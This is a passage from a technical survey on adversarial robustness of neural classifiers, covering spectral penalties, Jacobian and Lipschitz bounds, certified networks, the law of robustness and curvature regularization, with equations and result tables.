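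*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) analyzes linear classifiers on inputs with fixed total variance and a power-law spectrum, where the correct label depends on the first component. For any classifier with a given correlation to the correct rule, a steeper spectrum lowers the probability of a successful attack. But at the same exponent, a classifier that puts its stray weights, those on components that don't determine the label, on the low-variance tail is more vulnerable than one that puts them on the leading components. The analysis concerns the spectrum of the inputs rather than of a hidden layer, so it supports the explanation only by analogy. Measuring the readout weights of both groups' networks could test the explanation directly.

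#### The version of PGD

Some of the gains may come from the attack. Both papers write the PGD step with the gradient itself, not its sign, as

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\big(\delta + 0.01\,\nabla_x L\big).$$

After 40 such steps, a pixel has moved by at most 0.4 times the average absolute value of its gradient entry, so that average must be at least 0.25 for the pixel to reach a perturbation limit of 0.1. Gradients are usually much smaller when a network classifies an image with great confidence, so this attack may end well short of the limit. If each step used the sign of the gradient instead, 40 steps could reach any limit up to 0.4.

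A penalty that merely shrinks the gradients would protect against an attack that depends on their size, but not against FGSM, which uses only their signs. Gerum and colleagues found this pattern in the convolutional network trained on digits, where the strong penalty helped against PGD but not against FGSM. If their code follows the formula, gradient masking is a plausible explanation for that result.

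Gradient masking is a less plausible explanation for the dense networks, which also improved under FGSM. One of Nassar's reviewers saw no sign of masking, partly because accuracy under attack fell to zero at large perturbation budgets. But the same reviewer noticed that the curve for the Jacobian penalty never reached zero, and asked for a check with larger perturbations. The penalty's advantage could therefore be smaller than it looked, though it is unlikely to be entirely an artefact.

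### No replication on larger networks

No one seems to have published a replication of either group's robustness results since 2022, or tested an exponent penalty on a larger network with AutoAttack. The evidence that changing the exponent changes robustness therefore comes from small networks, two simple image sets and two basic attacks.

Nassar's penalty is hard to scale up because each batch must be at least as large as the widest regularized layer. The convolutional network in that study already needed batches of 6,000 images. Gerum's version is easier to use, since it needs only the eigenvalues within the fitting range. Kostousov and colleagues estimated only the first 40 components and could vary the exponent of a ResNet-50 from below 0.5 to above 1.2. The effective dimension fell as the exponent rose. They did not attack these networks, but running AutoAttack on versions trained with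 labels would be a fairly direct test of whether the exponent affects adversarial robustness.

Two later studies resemble these tests but measure or control something else. *Complexity Matters* (2024) measured "effective dimensionality", which there refers to the complexity of the whole model rather than the spread of variance in a layer. Across a large set of image classifiers, many of them in practical use, models with lower effective dimensionality were more robust, in a nearly linear relation. Adversarial training also lowered effective dimensionality. These results seem to favour Gerum's side, but they concern a different property, and the relation with robustness is a correlation that does not answer the causal question.

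Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, penalized the largest singular value of each hidden layer's weight matrix, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector:

$$R = \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\sigma_{\max}^2(W_l).$$

This "spectral" penalty limits how far a layer can stretch a perturbation but does not constrain the shape of the eigenspectrum. Yang and colleagues tested it on MNIST with a hidden layer of 2,000 units, the same width as in the two exponent studies. A gradient-free attack had to make larger changes to fool the regularized network, though the network's accuracy on clean images was slightly lower. The result supports limiting the stretch, but it is not evidence for any particular exponent.

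Shah and Raj addressed the original question more directly and used stronger attacks. They noticed that an adversarial perturbation changed the correlations between units much less in an adversarially trained network than in an ordinary one. To test whether stable correlations cause robustness, they built a layer that adjusts its activities over 16 steps to fit a fixed, learned pattern of covariation. The layer constrains which units vary together, but not how fast the eigenvalues fall.

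The gains were small under AutoAttack. On digits with a budget of 0.1, the new network classified 54.8% correctly, compared with 52.6% for an ordinary perceptron, but at 0.05 the ordinary perceptron did better, with 90.0% against 88.1%. On clothing images with a budget of 0.1, the new network scored 12.7% and the ordinary one 7.7%. When Shah and Raj trained both networks adversarially on digits, the ordinary perceptron did better at budgets of 0.3 and above. Even the small gains may overstate the improvement, because the layer's repeated adjustments may make its gradients less useful to an attack.

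## How far a smooth representation can move under a small perturbation

The spectral penalties did not control how steeply a network's output changes with its input, which attackers exploit directly. Researchers can estimate this steepness, penalize it during training or limit it by design. Limiting it gives the smoothness argument its strongest support, because a known limit makes it possible to prove that no small perturbation changes the labels of certain inputs. But the protection also depends on the margin, and theorems set a lower bound on the steepness of an accurate network of a given size.

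### A smooth score that is easy to move

Suppose a classifier computes one score, $s(x) = w \cdot x$, from the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit and chooses the class by the sign of $s$. Every weight is either $1/28$ or $-1/28$. The score is linear, so it is infinitely differentiable. If an attacker adds 0.1 to each pixel with a positive weight and subtracts 0.1 from each pixel with a negative weight, the score rises by $784 \times 0.1/28 = 2.8$. If the attacker instead chooses at random whether to add or subtract 0.1 at each pixel, the score typically moves by only about 0.1.

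If the pixels vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, the scores of ordinary images also have a standard deviation of 0.3, so the attack's shift of 2.8 is more than nine standard deviations.

Whether this score counts as steep depends on the norm. The weight vector has length 1, so the score never changes by more than the $\ell_2$ length of the perturbation. A change of 0.1 in all 784 pixels is long by this measure, with an $\ell_2$ length of 2.8. Its $\ell_\infty$ norm is only 0.1, and in that norm the score can change by up to 28 times the size of the perturbation.

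### Jacobians and Lipschitz constants

For a network with a vector of scores $z(x)$, the Jacobian is the matrix of first derivatives,

$$J(x)_{ki} = \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}, \qquad z(x+\delta) \approx z(x) + J(x)\,\delta.$$

A differentiable map has a Jacobian matrix $J(x)$ at each input $x$, but it has low sensitivity only if that matrix is small. The largest singular value of $J(x)$ is the greatest factor by which the network stretches a tiny perturbation of $x$.

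Lipschitz constants extend this to perturbations of any size. The global constant $L$ and the local constant $L_r(x)$ within a radius $r$ are

$$L = \sup_{x \ne x'} \frac{\|z(x)-z(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}, \qquad L_r(x) = \sup_{0<\|x'-x\|\le r} \frac{\|z(x)-z(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

For a differentiable network, the global $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value of the Jacobian over all inputs. Differentiability does not guarantee that this constant is finite, since $x^2$ is differentiable everywhere but has no finite global constant. Some functions with a finite constant are also not differentiable everywhere, such as $|x|$, which has a constant of 1 and a kink at zero.

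### What a limited slope guarantees

Suppose the scores have the $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant $L$, and the correct class $y$ leads the runner-up by a margin $M(x)$. The gap between $y$ and any other class $j$ is

$$z_y - z_j = (e_y - e_j)\cdot z,$$

where $e_k$ is the vector with a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. The vector $e_y - e_j$ has length $\sqrt 2$, and a perturbation $\delta$ moves $z$ by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. The gap therefore shrinks by at most $\sqrt 2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2$, and the label cannot change if

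$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{M(x)}{\sqrt 2\,L}.$$

A network with a global Lipschitz constant of $L = 1$ needs a margin of 0.2 to be safe from every perturbation of length below 36/255, a radius researchers often use in robustness tests. A local Lipschitz constant can replace the global one if it holds within a radius at least as large as the perturbation.

The guarantee is a minimum, and the nearest adversarial example may be much further away. For a linear score with two classes there is no such slack. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* gives the exact condition for any $\ell_q$ budget $\varepsilon$ with $q \ge 1$: an attacker can flip the label if and only if

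$$\varepsilon\,\|w\|_{q^*} \ge |w\cdot x|, \qquad \frac1q+\frac1{q^*}=1.$$

Against an $\ell_\infty$ attack, $\|w\|_{q^*}$ is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 28 in the example above.

A network with a large Lipschitz constant can still be robust if its output changes sharply only far from any input. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives an example with two training points from different classes and a function that jumps from one label to the other halfway between them. The function has no finite global Lipschitz constant, yet no perturbation shorter than half the distance between the points changes either label.

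### Why neither the slope nor the spectrum is enough

Multiplying a hidden layer's output by ten makes the layer ten times as steep without changing its spectral exponent. Dividing the readout weights by ten then keeps every predicted label the same. The steepness of a hidden layer therefore doesn't determine the network's robustness by itself.

The Lipschitz constant $L$ of the scores doesn't determine adversarial vulnerability by itself either. Multiplying only the readout by a constant $c > 0$ scales both $L$ and the margins by $c$ but changes no labels, so only the ratio of the margins to $L$ matters.

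Together, $L$ and the spectral exponent still do not determine robustness. If one readout uses a strong component of a layer and another uses a faint component of the same layer, the two can have equal Lipschitz constants, but the readout of the faint component typically has much smaller margins.

The networks in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) have an architecture that limits their Lipschitz constant, but their robustness still depends on the training loss. Raising the temperature in that loss favours accuracy over robustness.

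#### Weights in a power-law input spectrum

For linear classifiers, the ratio of slope to margin yields an exact probability. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* considers "consistent" attacks, which flip the classifier's label but leave the score of the true rule unchanged. With Gaussian inputs of covariance $\Sigma$, a classifier with weights $\hat w$ and an $\ell_2$ budget $\varepsilon$, such an attack exists with probability

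$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\,\|\hat w_\perp\|}{\sqrt{\hat w^\top \Sigma\, \hat w}}\right) - 1.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\hat w_\perp$ is the part of $\hat w$ perpendicular to the true rule. The numerator is the furthest an attacker can push the score without changing the correct answer, and the denominator is the typical size of the score.

The paper finds that stray weights on low-variance components make a classifier more vulnerable. This follows from the denominator, and the formula also gives the size of the effect. Suppose the input has 1,000 dimensions with a total variance of 1,000, the budget is 1, and the classifier's weights have a correlation of 0.5 with the true rule. If all dimensions have equal variance, an attack exists for 61% of inputs. If the variances fall as $1/n$ and the first component determines the true label, an attack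 exists for only 9% of inputs when the stray weights are on components 2 to 11, and for 12% when they are on later components.

In this example, the spectrum matters much more than the placement of the stray weights. But the steep spectrum helps only because the component that determines the label has the most variance. If the last component determined the label instead, with the stray weights spread over the other components beyond the 11th, the same formula would give 79%, which is worse than for a flat spectrum. Steeper decay therefore protects a linear classifier when the true label depends on high-variance directions, but can make it more vulnerable when the label depends on low-variance ones.

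### Penalizing the Jacobian

The most direct way to lower the slope is to add the squared entries of the Jacobian to the training loss:

$$R = \lambda_J\,\|J(x)\|_F^2 = \lambda_J \sum_{k,i} J(x)_{ki}^2.$$

The square root of this sum, the Frobenius norm, is never smaller than the largest singular value. With $C$ classes it is at most $\sqrt C$ times as large, so for ten classes it overstates the worst-case stretch by at most a factor of 3.2. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) reports that the regularization adds one backward pass to each training step.

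*Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) traces the idea of penalizing a network's Jacobian to a 2014 defence by Gu and Rigazio. Some early versions penalized each layer's Jacobian separately to save computation. As the 2019 paper points out, this restricts the network more than penalizing the Jacobian of the whole network does, probably because it also discourages one layer from stretching a perturbation that the next would shrink.

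Nassar's group found that a related penalty on the slope of the loss protected small networks trained on digits better than their spectral penalty did. But a Jacobian penalty acts only on the slope at the training images. An attacker moves an image a finite distance, and the slope can rise over that distance at a rate that depends on the second derivatives.

The penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing all scores by 100 cuts the penalty by a factor of 10,000 without changing any predicted label. Only the classification loss counteracts this shrinking.

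The scale of a network's scores can also make it look more robust than it is. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* describes a network trained with a softmax temperature of 100, which divides the scores by 100 before they become probabilities. The network seemed to resist FGSM and PGD when the attacker used a temperature of 1, because the undivided scores made the softmax overconfident and masked the gradients. It proved fragile when the attacker used a temperature of 100.

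### Local slopes in trained networks

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, asked whether a network can have a low slope near every image and still classify accurately. They first measured the distance between classes. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels differ by 0.212 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, about seven times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031. In MNIST, the closest such pair differs by 0.737.

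They then proved that a suitable classifier exists whenever different classes are at least $2r$ apart. Define one score per class as the distance to the nearest possible member of that class, divided by $r$:

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x, \mathcal X^{(i)}\big),$$

and choose the class with the lowest score. By the triangle inequality, each score changes by at most $1/r$ per unit of distance. An image from class $y$ has $f_y = 0$ and every other score at least 2. A perturbation of size $r$ can raise $f_y$ to at most 1 and lower the others to no less than 1, so the correct class is never overtaken. For the CIFAR-10 training images, $r$ is 0.106, or about 27/255.

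The proof shows that such a function exists, but it doesn't show that a network can learn it. Computing the scores requires the distance to every possible picture of a cat or a truck. Someone with only the training images would have to use distances to those instead. The result would be a nearest-neighbour classifier on raw pixels, which usually does badly on new photographs. Yang and colleagues use the theorem to argue that accuracy and robustness need not conflict in principle, and that current training methods cause the trade-off.

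They also estimated the local slopes of networks trained in several ways. For each test image, they used ten gradient steps to search within the budget for the point that maximized the ratio of output change to input change, then averaged the results. The table shows some of their figures for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 and a ten-step PGD attack. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalizes changes in the output under attack.

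| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Estimated local Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7% | 21.3% | 28.5 |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26.2 |
| TRADES, strongest setting | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13.1 |

Networks with lower slopes were generally more robust, as the smoothness argument predicts. But the adversarially trained network was twice as robust as the one trained with the gradient penalty, even though their slopes were nearly the same. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the network trained with the mildest setting of TRADES had a slope seven times that of the adversarially trained network, but was only 2.4 points less accurate under attack.

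Part of the mismatch probably comes from the margins, because the measure doesn't divide by them. The search also gives only a lower bound on the true local constant, since a better search might find a steeper direction. If the gradient penalty made steep directions harder to find, the network trained with it would look smoother than it is.

Low slopes near the training images also carried over poorly to new images. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 50 percentage points more accurate on attacked training images than on attacked test images. The network trained with the gradient penalty had a gap of only 4 points, but it was much less robust on both sets.

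### Networks with a built-in limit

A penalty lowers the slope but doesn't guarantee an upper bound on it. A designer can instead build the network from layers that never lengthen a perturbation, meaning that each has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so it is also at most 1. Every test image with a large enough margin then gets a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within a given radius changes its predicted label. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network both classifies correctly and certifies.

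The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants usually far overestimates how much an ordinary network can stretch a perturbation. If one layer stretches the first coordinate tenfold and shrinks the second tenfold, and the next layer does the reverse, the product is 100, but together the layers stretch nothing. Better methods can reduce this overestimate. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports tightening a certified bound on CIFAR-10 from 35.45 to 13.58.

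*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids most of the slack by using layers that preserve length. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect a vector without stretching it. The network mixes information between positions in the image by shifting some features by one position, wrapping those at the edge round to the other side. Hu and colleagues proved that such a shift, with or without a change of sign, is the only single-channel convolution that preserves all distances. The activation function replaces some entries with their absolute values.

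The absolute value has a kink at zero, so this network is not differentiable everywhere. Its guarantee comes entirely from low sensitivity. The table shows results for the largest models as of January 2026, with all radii in the $\ell_2$ norm.

| Data set | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% at 36/255; 55.8% at 108/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% at 36/255; 28.3% at 108/255 |
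| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% at 36/255 |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% at 1 |

Stronger attacks cannot lower these certified accuracy figures, and gradient masking cannot inflate them. They are the best evidence that some form of smoothness protects a network, because the limit on the slope provably guarantees the protection. True robust accuracy may be higher, but computing it exactly is NP-hard in general, so *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) uses certified accuracy as a conservative substitute.

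The radii are small, however. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows perturbations with an $\ell_2$ length of up to 1.7, twelve times a radius of 36/255, so these results aren't comparable with the 73.71% at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard.

The same experiments confirm that a network's Lipschitz constant does not determine its clean or certified accuracy. Both ImageNet models in the table have a constant of 1, but Hu and colleagues trained them for different radii, and their clean accuracies differ by 16 points. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, an older network with the same constant had 71.6% clean accuracy and 49.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255, whereas a LipNeXt model had 85.0% and 43.3%.

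Larger networks helped only under some conditions. On 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the network's width raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, a model four times as large had higher clean accuracy but slightly lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small data set and added synthetic images to counter it.

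### The law of robustness

A theorem suggests why low slopes may call for such large networks. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered a model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy examples in $d$ dimensions. If its training error is below the noise level, then with high probability

$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the noise and the fit. Fitting $n$ labels at all takes about $n$ parameters. Fitting them with a constant slope takes about $nd$.

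The proof starts with a single function chosen before the data are seen. Bubeck and Sellke assume that the data satisfy isoperimetry, which means that in high dimensions a function with a low slope is nearly constant over most of the input space. This holds for Gaussian data and for points spread evenly over a sphere. A nearly constant function can't match labels that are randomly 1 or −1, so the chance that it fits all $n$ examples is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. If we ignore logarithms, a class with $p$ parameters contains about $e^p$ different functions after rounding. One of them can fit the data only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, and rearranging this gives the law.

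Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with MNIST experiments by Mądry's group, and called the comparison highly speculative. If the digits vary in 15 to 150 independent ways, $nd$ is between one and ten million. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped at about 200,000 parameters and was still rising slowly at about 3 million. For ImageNet, they estimated that good robust models would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, well more than the robust networks of the time had.

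The universal law of robustness has less bearing on adversarial examples than its name suggests. It concerns the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, and a function's steep parts can all lie where there are no images, such as between two training points. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data with an exponentially small average squared slope. The law also assumes that the model fits noise, so it doesn't apply to a model that stops training when its error reaches the noise level.

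#### Later versions

Follow-up work has relaxed the assumptions one by one. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops isoperimetry and proves a weaker bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ for any data in a bounded region. It also proves a bound of order $n^{1/d}$ that holds regardless of the model's parameter count.

Bubeck and Sellke's proof requires weights of moderate size, and they showed that three-layer networks with unlimited weights can violate the law. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved that the law holds for two-layer networks with piecewise-linear activations, whatever the size of their weights. With $m$ hidden units, the slope is at least of order $\sqrt{n/m}$, up to a logarithmic factor. In the proof, each unit bends the function along a flat surface, creating a kink. Bends along different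 surfaces can't cancel, so on a ball a function with slope $L$ has no bend sharper than $2L$. This limits how many essentially different functions the network can produce. The argument doesn't carry over directly to smooth activations, which have no kinks.

*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) extends the law to data with heavier tails, mixtures of unlike groups, models with several outputs, and examples that depend on one another. It also gives every constant explicitly, which shows how far the proved bound is from practical networks. The bound contains a factor of 1/512. For Gaussian data with the size and pixel count of MNIST, the bound on the slope exceeds 1 only for models with fewer than about 50 parameters. Peter did not try to optimize the constants, so the law is useful mainly for how the slope scales with $n$, $d$ and $p$.

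Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee a low slope either. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues that networks with random, fixed hidden weights stay fragile at any size, by the measure used in that work. They also studied networks linearized around their starting weights, which do reach the law's limit with about $nd$ parameters if the activation function is symmetric about zero.

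More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connected the law to robustness on new images, which Bubeck and Sellke had left open. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise level, $\hat R$ the squared error on clean training data and $\rho$ the size of the perturbations. For a function with slope $L$, the error under attack is higher on new data than on training data by at least

$$\sigma^2 - \big(\sqrt{\hat R} + L\rho\big)^2.$$

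With $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, $\hat R = 0.05$, $L = 1$ and $\rho = 0.05$, the attacked training error is at most 0.075, while the attacked test error is at least 0.1. A low slope limits how far an attack can move the model's outputs from what it has fitted, even where it has fitted label noise. This may explain part of the gap that Yang and colleagues found, though image labels contain little noise.

### Random networks with smooth activations

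If differentiability protected networks, those with smooth activation functions should be harder to fool. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, proved that it doesn't help a network with random weights. They studied

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x), \qquad \|x\|_2 = \sqrt d,$$

with Gaussian weights scaled so that $f(x)$ is typically of order 1. The attacker takes one step along the gradient, towards the opposite sign. As the dimension grows, this flips the sign of $f$ with a probability that approaches 1, and the size of the step relative to $x$ shrinks to zero.

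The theorem covers any continuous, non-constant activation whose derivative is continuous almost everywhere and grows no faster than a polynomial. This includes both ReLU and tanh, which is infinitely differentiable. The theorem sets no upper limit on the width $m$. Earlier proofs required the width to be less than exponential, which left open whether very wide networks might be safe.

The ratio of margin to slope again explains this. Montanari and Wu show that the gradient is close to a random Gaussian vector with a length of order 1. The score is also of order 1, so a step with a length of order 1 reaches the boundary. The input is much longer, with length $\sqrt d$, which is 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

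The activation function affects only the constant. For a wide network, the typical score divided by the slope is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\sigma(g)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\sigma'(g)^2}}, \qquad g \sim \mathcal N(0,1),$$

which is 1 for ReLU and about 0.92 for tanh. By this estimate, the smooth network is slightly closer to its decision boundary than the one with kinks.

Random weights describe a network before training, and training can change both the margin and the slope. Montanari and Wu mention a proof from the same year that trained two-layer ReLU networks are also fragile, but it applies only when there are at most about $\sqrt d$ training examples. The random-network theorem therefore shows that smooth activations are not a sufficient defence, but not whether they help during adversarial training.

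### How perturbations grow from layer to layer

A deep network can amplify a perturbation a little at each layer and end up with a large change. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, measure this growth with a quantity from the study of chaos, the finite-time Lyapunov exponent. If $J_K(x)$ is the Jacobian of the first $K$ layers and $\sigma_{\max}$ its largest singular value, the exponent is

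$$\frac1K \log \sigma_{\max}\big(J_K(x)\big).$$

A value of 0.4 over ten layers means that the most sensitive direction grows 55-fold.

Panahi and colleagues proved that two classifiers can have the same decision boundary but amplify perturbations very differently. They compared the best possible scores for two Gaussian classes under two common losses. For example, if the class means are 4 apart and each class has a standard deviation of 1, cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, gives a score of $4r$ at a signed distance $r$ from the boundary. Squared error with targets of 1 and −1 gives $\tanh 2r$.

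| Loss | Slope at the boundary | Slope at a class mean | Distance guaranteed at a class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Squared error | 2 | 0.003 | 0.5 |

The last column gives the guarantee for a single score, which is the score divided by the global Lipschitz constant. The two classifiers are equally robust because they give every input the same label, and the true distance to the boundary is 2 for both. Yet the second seems about 1,500 times smoother when judged by its slope at a typical image, and four times less robust when judged by its guarantee.

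A hidden layer can stretch a perturbation in a direction that doesn't affect the readout, and this stretching has no effect on the label. Panahi and colleagues therefore distinguish a perturbation's total growth in a hidden layer from the part of that growth that affects the readout. They also found that with three or more classes, sensitivity can even be lowest at a decision boundary, so strong amplification doesn't reliably show where labels change.

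Measurements on a language model suggest that the last layer matters most, though the evidence is only correlational. In *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox*, Sapenov and Sapenov (2026) examined BERT, a 12-layer text model, after additional training on a classification task. For each layer they computed a condition number, the Jacobian's largest singular value divided by a low one. At the 12th layer it averaged 20.2 for clean texts and 38.5 for texts altered by an attack. There was almost no difference in layers 1 to 9, or in any reported layer before the additional training.

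The condition number measures how unevenly a layer stretches perturbations. It doesn't measure how much the layer stretches them, since multiplying the layer's activities by ten would leave the condition number unchanged. Altered texts also tend to lie just across the decision boundary, where the condition number may be high for any text. Comparing them with clean texts that the model classifies with equally low confidence would show whether the attack itself affects the condition number.

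## Curvature of the loss and smooth activation functions

A penalty on the Jacobian controls a network's slope only at the training images. Curvature measures how fast the slope changes as an attacker perturbs them. Researchers have reduced curvature with training penalties and with activation functions without kinks, and both methods have produced more robust networks. It is less clear whether the lower curvature caused the robustness, partly because papers define "curvature" differently.

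### Four kinds of curvature

With the weights and the label fixed, the loss is a function $\ell(x)$ of the image alone. Its second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian:

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}.$$

Each eigenvalue of $H$ is the curvature of the loss along one direction in the space of images. Differentiating the loss twice with respect to the weights instead gives a second Hessian, which measures curvature as the weights change and the image stays fixed. A flat minimum is a set of trained weights where the eigenvalues of this second Hessian are small.

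The decision boundary has a curvature of its own. If $F = z_i - z_j$ is the gap between the correct class and another class, the boundary is the surface $F = 0$, and its curvature in a unit direction $v$ along the surface is

$$-\frac{v^\top (\nabla^2 F)\, v}{\|\nabla F\|}.$$

The boundary bends around the image if the value is positive and away from it if the value is negative. Finally, the representations of all inputs on the data manifold form a surface in each hidden layer called the hidden manifold, which can be bent or folded.

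In logistic regression, for example, these quantities can disagree widely. Let $w$ be the model's weights and $p$ the probability it assigns to the correct class.

| Curvature of | Largest value for logistic regression |
|---|---|
| The loss over inputs | $p(1-p)\,\|w\|^2$ |
| The loss over weights | $p(1-p)\,\|x\|^2$ |
| The decision boundary | 0 |
| The hidden manifold | None, as there is no hidden layer |

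Its boundary is perfectly flat, yet FGSM easily fooled such a classifier, because a flat boundary can still be very close.

### When curvature adds to an attack

For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss is approximately

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta, \qquad g = \nabla\ell(x).$$

The gradient term grows in proportion to the length of the perturbation, and the curvature term grows with its square. Suppose the gradient $g$ points along the direction of largest curvature $\nu > 0$. A step of length $\rho$ in that direction adds $\|g\|\rho + \frac12\nu\rho^2$ to the loss. The two terms are equal at $\rho = 2\|g\|/\nu$, so the gradient term is larger for shorter steps and the curvature term is larger for longer ones.

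Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, used this expansion to bound the smallest perturbation that changes a label. If the loss has to rise by $c$ before a two-class network changes its answer, that perturbation has a length of at least

$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right).$$

The bound is exact when the gradient lies along the direction of largest curvature. With $\|g\| = c = 1$, the distance is 1 for a loss without curvature, 0.73 at $\nu = 1$, 0.36 at $\nu = 10$ and 0.13 at $\nu = 100$. The distance is about $c/\|g\|$ when $\nu$ is small and about $\sqrt{2c/\nu}$, regardless of the gradient, when $\nu$ is large. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the cosine between the gradient and the direction of largest curvature averaged 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions, and it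 rose to 0.90 after some adversarial training.

The expansion can fail badly for a confident network. Take a logistic regression with weights of length 1 and an image at a distance of 5 from the boundary. At the image, the gradient of the loss is 0.0067 and the curvature is 0.0066, so the formula gives a distance of 13.4 instead of 5. The error arises because the loss is nearly flat around the image and only starts to climb further out, and second derivatives at the image don't capture that climb.

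### Penalizing the curvature of the loss

Moosavi-Dezfooli's group first took networks with ordinary training, trained them on adversarial examples for up to 20 more epochs, and found that the largest eigenvalues of $H$ dropped sharply. They estimated curvature from the change in the gradient over a short but finite step. This matters for ReLU networks because their scores have second derivatives of zero almost everywhere, even when the slope changes quickly over a larger distance.

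The additional training also narrowed the gap between weak and strong attacks. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, the original CIFAR-10 network had 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. After the additional training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. When the gradient barely changes within the budget, a one-step attack is nearly as effective as a twenty-step attack.

To test whether low curvature causes robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues imposed it without adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, adds the penalty

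$$\big\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\big\|^2,$$

where $z$ is the sign of the gradient scaled to length 1 and $h$ is the step size. They fine-tuned trained networks with it for 20 epochs and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.0% to 36.3% for a ResNet-18 and to 41.4% for a larger network, compared with 43.7% and 45.8% for adversarial training. A gradient-free attack did no better than PGD on the larger network, so gradient masking probably doesn't explain the gain. They concluded that lower curvature drives the robustness of adversarially trained networks and is not a by-product.

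The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The formula above holds the gradient fixed while the curvature varies, but the penalty can also change the gradient, since a network can reduce the difference between two gradients by making both smaller.

#### Local linearity

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, replaced the Hessian with the largest error of the linear approximation anywhere inside the budget:

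$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)\big|.$$

Networks trained adversarially with only one or two steps of PGD had a $\gamma$ of around 10, compared with around 0.1 for networks trained with four or more steps. The weakly trained networks had learned a convoluted loss surface that made short attacks unreliable.

By the triangle inequality, an attack raises the loss by at most $|\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)| + \gamma$. A low $\gamma$ also limits the gradient term, because a loss is never negative. If moving by $\delta$ raises the linear approximation by some amount, moving by $-\delta$ lowers it by the same amount, and the true loss there must still be at least zero. The amount is therefore at most $\ell(x)+\gamma$, and

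$$\ell(x+\delta) \le 2\,\ell(x) + 2\gamma.$$

If the loss at the image is 0.05 and $\gamma = 0.1$, no perturbation within the budget can raise the loss above 0.3. The correct class then keeps a probability of at least 74%, so the predicted label cannot change.

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on linearity, but the conflict is only apparent because they meant linear scores, not a linear loss. Even when the score is linear, the loss is almost flat on the correct side of the boundary and climbs steeply on the other. A loss that is both low and nearly linear throughout the perturbation budget cannot climb this way.

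Qin's group trained with a penalty on $\gamma$ and on the gradient term. The table shows their comparison on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, using the same wide residual network throughout. Softplus, $\log(1+e^z)$, is a smooth version of ReLU.

| Training | Units | Clean | Weak attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | ReLU | 85.6% | 56.3% | 46.9% |
| Adversarial | Softplus | 85.3% | 57.9% | 49.8% |
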